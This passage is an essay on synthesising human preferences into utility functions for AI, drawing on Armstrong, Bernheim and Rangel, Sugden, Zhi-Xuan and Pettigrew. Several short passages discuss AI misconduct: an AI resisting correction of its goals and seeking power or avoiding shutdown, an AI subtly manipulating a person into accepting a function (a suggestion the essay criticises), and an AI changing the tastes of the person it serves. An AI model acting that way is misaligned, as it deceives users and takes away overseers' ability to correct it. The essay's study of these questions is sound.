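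The criticism works well against the claim that correct reasoning must produce consistent preferences, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. If one of them steps in front of a car, that isn't evidence of a preference for being hit.

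Bernheim replied to critics of this kind of economics in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). His own method doesn't assume that people have an inner rational agent or a complete set of true preferences, and he accepts that they may form an overall judgement only when they have to make one. Under his method, an economist should disregard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, as the visitors did. The economist should count all other choices, even if they conflict, and rank one option above another only if those choices consistently support that ranking.

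Bernheim's method answers much of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism, because it corrects mistakes about the options without inventing an underlying preference. Its results still depend a good deal on what counts as a misunderstanding. If Anna eats cake at nine in the evening, forgetting how she will feel in the morning, one economist might call that a misunderstanding and another a different preference. If she understands both options and still takes whichever the cafeteria displays first, the method leaves cake and fruit unranked, so no single utility function can represent the result.

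## Whether one utility function is the right goal

If Anna has no settled preference between cake and fruit, a builder can either invent one or give up on representing her with a utility function. Armstrong admits that human preferences are very far from being utility functions, but he gives two practical reasons for producing one anyway.

### Stability and portability

Armstrong's first reason is that a utility function tends to stay the same in an agent that can rewrite its own goals. Suppose an AI maximises a function *U* and considers replacing it with *V*. It judges the change by *U*, and pursuing *V* would usually score lower on *U*, so it keeps *U*. An agent with circular preferences, however, has a reason to change them, because a trader can lead it through a circle of trades and charge a fee for each one. Armstrong expects people's preferences to become stable soon anyway, and he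 would rather start with a stable synthesis than let an unstable one change until it happened to become stable.

This is a good argument about machines that can rewrite themselves, but Anna can't edit her preferences like that, and Armstrong notes that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are. A fixed function still lets her gain skills and knowledge. He finds real changes of value harder to include, because allowing them would make the AI somewhat less efficient.

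Stability is also dangerous if the function is wrong. An AI that keeps *U* because every alternative scores worse on *U* has the same reason to stop its designers from correcting *U*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites results showing that maximisers of many different utility functions would seek power and avoid being shut down.

Armstrong's reason would be stronger if rationality required every agent to fill the gaps in its ranking. Johan Gustafsson has argued that it does, because gaps let other people exploit you. Suppose Anna has a job abroad with a good flat. She can't rank living near her parents against this job, or against the same job with a slightly worse flat. She gives up the job to live near her parents, then gives that up for the job with the worse flat. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has ended up with something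 worse than she started with.

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that she can protect herself by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up the good flat, she won't take the worse one. She has to remember what she has turned down, which is easy for an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself.

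Armstrong's second reason is that a utility function is easier to move between agents or situations than other kinds of goal. A builder could work out Anna's function once and give it to every AI that acts for her. But a function that is easy to copy may still work badly in a new situation. Chatbot developers often learn a function from people's judgements of how well an answer follows instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such functions to work poorly outside that context.

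The discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives a similar example about health. Someone who cares about health in general and someone who cares about keeping her present organs in working order may make the same choices today, so a utility function that fits those choices could belong to either of them. But if technology made it possible to become a healthy cyborg, the first might agree to it and the second might refuse.

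Both reasons support giving an AI a utility function, but neither shows that Anna's preferences have that form. One reader of Armstrong's agenda agreed that we need a formal way to synthesise preferences, but was not convinced that the result should be a utility function.

### Leaving some options unranked

The main alternative to a single utility function is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. An unranked pair isn't a tie. If Anna were exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra £100 a year in one would make her prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two options, and adding £100 to one of them probably wouldn't change that.

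*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the usual way of collecting preferences for AI training hides such gaps. People have to pick one of two answers and can't say that they are unable to compare them, so a rational person can look irrational. For example, one common model assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*βU*), where *U* is the option's utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the would-be emigrant picks each country half the time, the model gives both the same utility. With *β* at 1, it then predicts that improving one country by one unit of utility will raise its share of the choices to 73%. But someone who can't compare the two countries might still choose each half the time.

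Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that any weighted sum of such values is arbitrary, because there are no right weights to discover. If that is true, no utility function can represent anyone's values completely. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that someone buying groceries can usually trade quality against cost, so a utility function may work well there. A builder could use one for Anna's shopping and a partial ranking for choosing where she lives.

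Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for building a partial ranking from a person's choices:

- Option *x* ranks above option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the framing.

The framing includes the default, the order of the options and the time at which the person decides. Hunger belongs to the outcome because it changes what eating is like. To tell framing from outcome, Bernheim and Rangel imagine that a planner chooses for the person. A red car is just as red if the planner picks it, so its colour belongs to the outcome. The description "chosen by Anna at twenty" is no longer true if the planner chooses, so it belongs to the framing.

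Suppose Anna could also live in a small town, and her two selves rate the four places as follows.

| | Abroad (A) | Capital (B) | Near parents (C) | Small town (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at twenty | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Anna at forty | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

If each self chooses the place she rates highest, neither will choose the small town when the capital is available, so B ranks above D. The selves disagree about each of the other five pairs, so the rule leaves those unranked. In this case, the rule gives the same result as requiring the selves to be unanimous.

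A weighted average also puts B above D, whatever the weights. The order of every other pair depends on the weights. The partial ranking therefore contains only the comparisons that hold under every weighting. Multiplying the older self's numbers by ten doesn't change the partial ranking, so the builder doesn't need to put the two selves on a common scale.

The rule also avoids the circular rankings that majority voting can produce. If *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, Anna could not choose any of them when she had all three options, because each would rank below another. But she would choose something, so the rule cannot produce such a ranking.

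However, the ranking isn't always transitive. Anna might choose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *x* when all three are available, but *z* when only *x* and *z* are available. Then *x* ranks above *y* and *y* above *z*, but *x* and *z* are unranked.

### What to do about the gaps

In Anna's case, the rule eliminates the small town but doesn't choose between the other three places. There are 24 ways to rank four places without ties, and 12 of them put B above D. The rule gives no reason to prefer any one of the 12.

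Bernheim and Rangel would accept that ambiguity. An economist can do so by reporting that a policy's effect on some people is unclear, but an AI that manages Anna's affairs may have to act. It could ask her, which lets her present self decide. It could leave her where she is, which favours whichever self chose her present home. It could use weights to choose among the three remaining places, though the weights would then determine where she lives. Asking her seems best when she can easily reverse the decision, because her later self can then correct a mistake.

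The rule may also leave almost everything unranked. Each self or framing the builder adds can remove a ranking but can't create one. If Anna had one bad week in which she hated big cities and would have chosen the small town over the capital, B would no longer rank above D, and the table would contain no ranked pairs.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule can't rank everything, and that choices might be almost useless as a guide if one included every conceivable situation. But they answer that no other rule ranks more without sometimes overruling a choice. For example, a rule that ranked living abroad above the capital would imply that Anna at forty was wrong to choose the capital. They also show that the standard method gives approximately the right answer for someone whose choices are nearly consistent. That is reassuring about most of Anna's shopping, but it doesn't help much with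 where she should live, because her selves disagree strongly about that.

Bernheim recommends excluding choices that Anna made when she was confused, which can close some of the gaps. But he and Rangel don't think this settles conflicts between choices made at different times. One could ignore her choice of cake at nine in the evening because temptation distorted it, or ignore the plan she made after breakfast because she couldn't yet appreciate how good the cake would be. Her choices alone don't show which argument is right.

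Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that even confusion is hard to identify. He discusses an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues described the same investment in two ways, as $100 that will become $200 in ten years and as $100 that will earn about 7.2% a year. Someone might value the two offers differently. If she doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers trust her valuation of the first offer. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. He may be right about someone who never thinks about the final payment. But someone who expects the second offer to pay $172, because she has added 7.2% of the original sum ten times, has made a factual mistake. The builder could discover this by asking how much she expects to receive.

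### Protecting opportunities

Sugden would rather protect people's opportunities than satisfy their preferences. He thinks preferences depend on context "all the way down". A passing cue can change what Anna thinks matters in life as easily as it changes which snack she wants, so the builder won't find consistent aims beneath her inconsistent choices.

He gives the example of choosing a pension plan at thirty. You can know that a larger pension is better for you than a smaller one without knowing what you will want at seventy or eighty. You might spend the money on a cruise or on dementia care, help your children buy homes, or leave it to charity. Similarly, an AI could help Anna stay healthy and save money without predicting where she will want to live when she retires.

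Cass Sunstein objects that the kind of life people are able to have matters most. Sugden replies that he is advising citizens on which economic arrangements they have reason to want, not judging from outside what matters in their lives. A financial adviser can likewise recommend a larger pension without telling a client how to live.

The pension example is easy because the larger pension allows everything that the smaller one does. Many of Anna's choices aren't like that. A job abroad, for example, would open some careers and close others. Counting her options would give ten almost identical flats more weight than one flat and one house. The builder could instead rank one set of options above another only when it contains everything in the other set and something more. But that ranking is partial too, and it wouldn't compare the job abroad with a job near her parents. Sugden has extended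 his criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide, but that is a different task from choosing between one person's careers.

### Values behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a builder who starts with preferences starts too late, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. The statement that Anna prefers living abroad to living near her parents doesn't explain why. They call preference a "thin" concept for this reason. Health, beauty and humour are "thick" concepts, which describe something and evaluate it at the same time. They model a decision in three steps:

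- **Evaluate.** The person judges the options by each of her values separately.
- **Commensurate.** She weighs the values against each other where she can, and leaves options unranked where she can't.
- **Decide.** She acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

Suppose Anna wants to live abroad because she values independence, and then a job comes up near her parents that would give her just as much independence. An AI that had recorded only her preference for living abroad might still buy her plane ticket, while one that had also recorded her reason would tell her about the job.

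The first step resembles Armstrong's collection of partial preferences, but he adds them all up, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let a person stop without reaching an overall verdict. They grant that utility functions are usefully compact. A list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would take up far too much space and give little guidance in a new situation.

They would have a personal AI follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The AI could follow these standards when Anna's preferences conflict. For example, a good assistant would ask her before making an expensive, irreversible booking. It is less clear what a good assistant would do when Anna asks at nine in the evening for the cake she told it after breakfast to refuse.

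Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that gaps in an AI's own ranking could make it safer. An AI that maximises one total over time can gain by changing the person it serves, as Bob's did. To prevent this, they adapt an idea of Thornley's and propose that an AI should compare two courses of events only if they contain the same contexts at the same times. By "context" they mean something like the instructions a user has given, but we could also count Anna's tastes as context. The AI would then serve her as well as it could, whatever her tastes were, and would gain nothing by changing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale. The AI might also change her tastes as a side effect of something else, since it wouldn't rank leaving them alone above changing them.

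Later papers make related criticisms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that current methods of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for both institutions and AI systems.

A richer model of Anna's values would help an AI understand each of her selves, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between them. She may care more about independence at twenty and more about her family at forty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a builder can solve this problem by weighting the selves, partly because weighting ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

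### Being told what one wants

A person might reject a utility function simply because an AI told them it was theirs. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong calls this the "You're not the boss of me!" problem. He thinks many people would insist on principle that their values differed from whatever the AI had calculated.

He suggests that the AI can ignore a person's objection if she would object equally to every function. Suppose Anna dislikes being told what she wants, and this takes 5 points off whichever function the AI announces. Subtracting 5 from every function leaves their order the same. If her objection varies between functions, the AI can weigh it against what each function is otherwise worth to her. For example, a function that the AI calculates alone might be worth 10 to her before her objection is counted, and one that she helps to build might be worth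 only 8, because she makes mistakes. If her objection takes 5 points off the first and 1 off the second, the second is better by 7 to 5.

This reasoning leaves out the option of having no function. If Anna objects equally to every function but wouldn't object to having none, her objection is no reason to choose one function over another, but it does count against building any of them.

In his research agenda, Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also says that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel more. This is a strong objection, and manipulating Anna would also remove one of the best signs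 that the builder had made a mistake, because she might be objecting to what the function contains.

### Autonomy and later selves

Even if Anna accepts her function now, she may reject it later. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks what autonomy means for someone whose preferences change. On a common view, people are autonomous if they would endorse their preferences on reflection. But if they only need to endorse a preference while they have it, an addict could count as autonomous. If they must have endorsed it earlier, many parents wouldn't count, because they didn't endorse their current preferences before they had children.

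It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each self. In Pettigrew's example, it is one o'clock and he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather not log on than spend half an hour there, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay that long. He could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, the app helps him live as he wants for most of the day. If it belongs to each self, the app takes away the option that his self at five past one would have chosen. A builder who wanted to protect Pettigrew's opportunities would have the same difficulty, because banning the app would take an option away from his earlier self.

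An AI that followed one fixed function for Anna's whole life would restrict her later selves much more than the app does. This resembles what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which a person picks the plan that best satisfies her present preferences and then sticks to it. Pettigrew objects that someone with a plan for her entire life could never rationally form a new preference and act on it. A partial ranking is less restrictive because it binds Anna only where all her selves agree. But it doesn't protect her later selves when they disagree with her present self and the AI has to act. Pettigrew doesn't claim to have solved these problems.

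### No actual preferences to check

So far we have assumed that Anna has at least some preferences that a builder could get right or wrong. A reader who replied to Armstrong's agenda questioned this, arguing that a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under a simplified description that treats the cluster as someone who wants things. On this view, the utility function is part of the AI's model of Anna. Once the builder has chosen a kind of model and a procedure for learning values, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its answer against, and it can only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this was one of the reasons he spoke of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

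*Some Comments* explains that the choice of description matters because human values appear only in descriptions that are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI trained only to predict Anna as accurately as possible might represent her in terms of her cells, and nothing in that description would correspond to her wish to live abroad.

Some models of Anna are still better than others. Temperature also belongs to a simplified description of atoms, and a thermometer can still be wrong. If a model implied that Anna enjoyed toothache, her visits to the dentist would be evidence against it. But there is no similar test for how much her wish at twenty should count relative to her wish at forty. The builder could ask Anna how she wants the AI to model her, but her answer might also change between twenty and forty.
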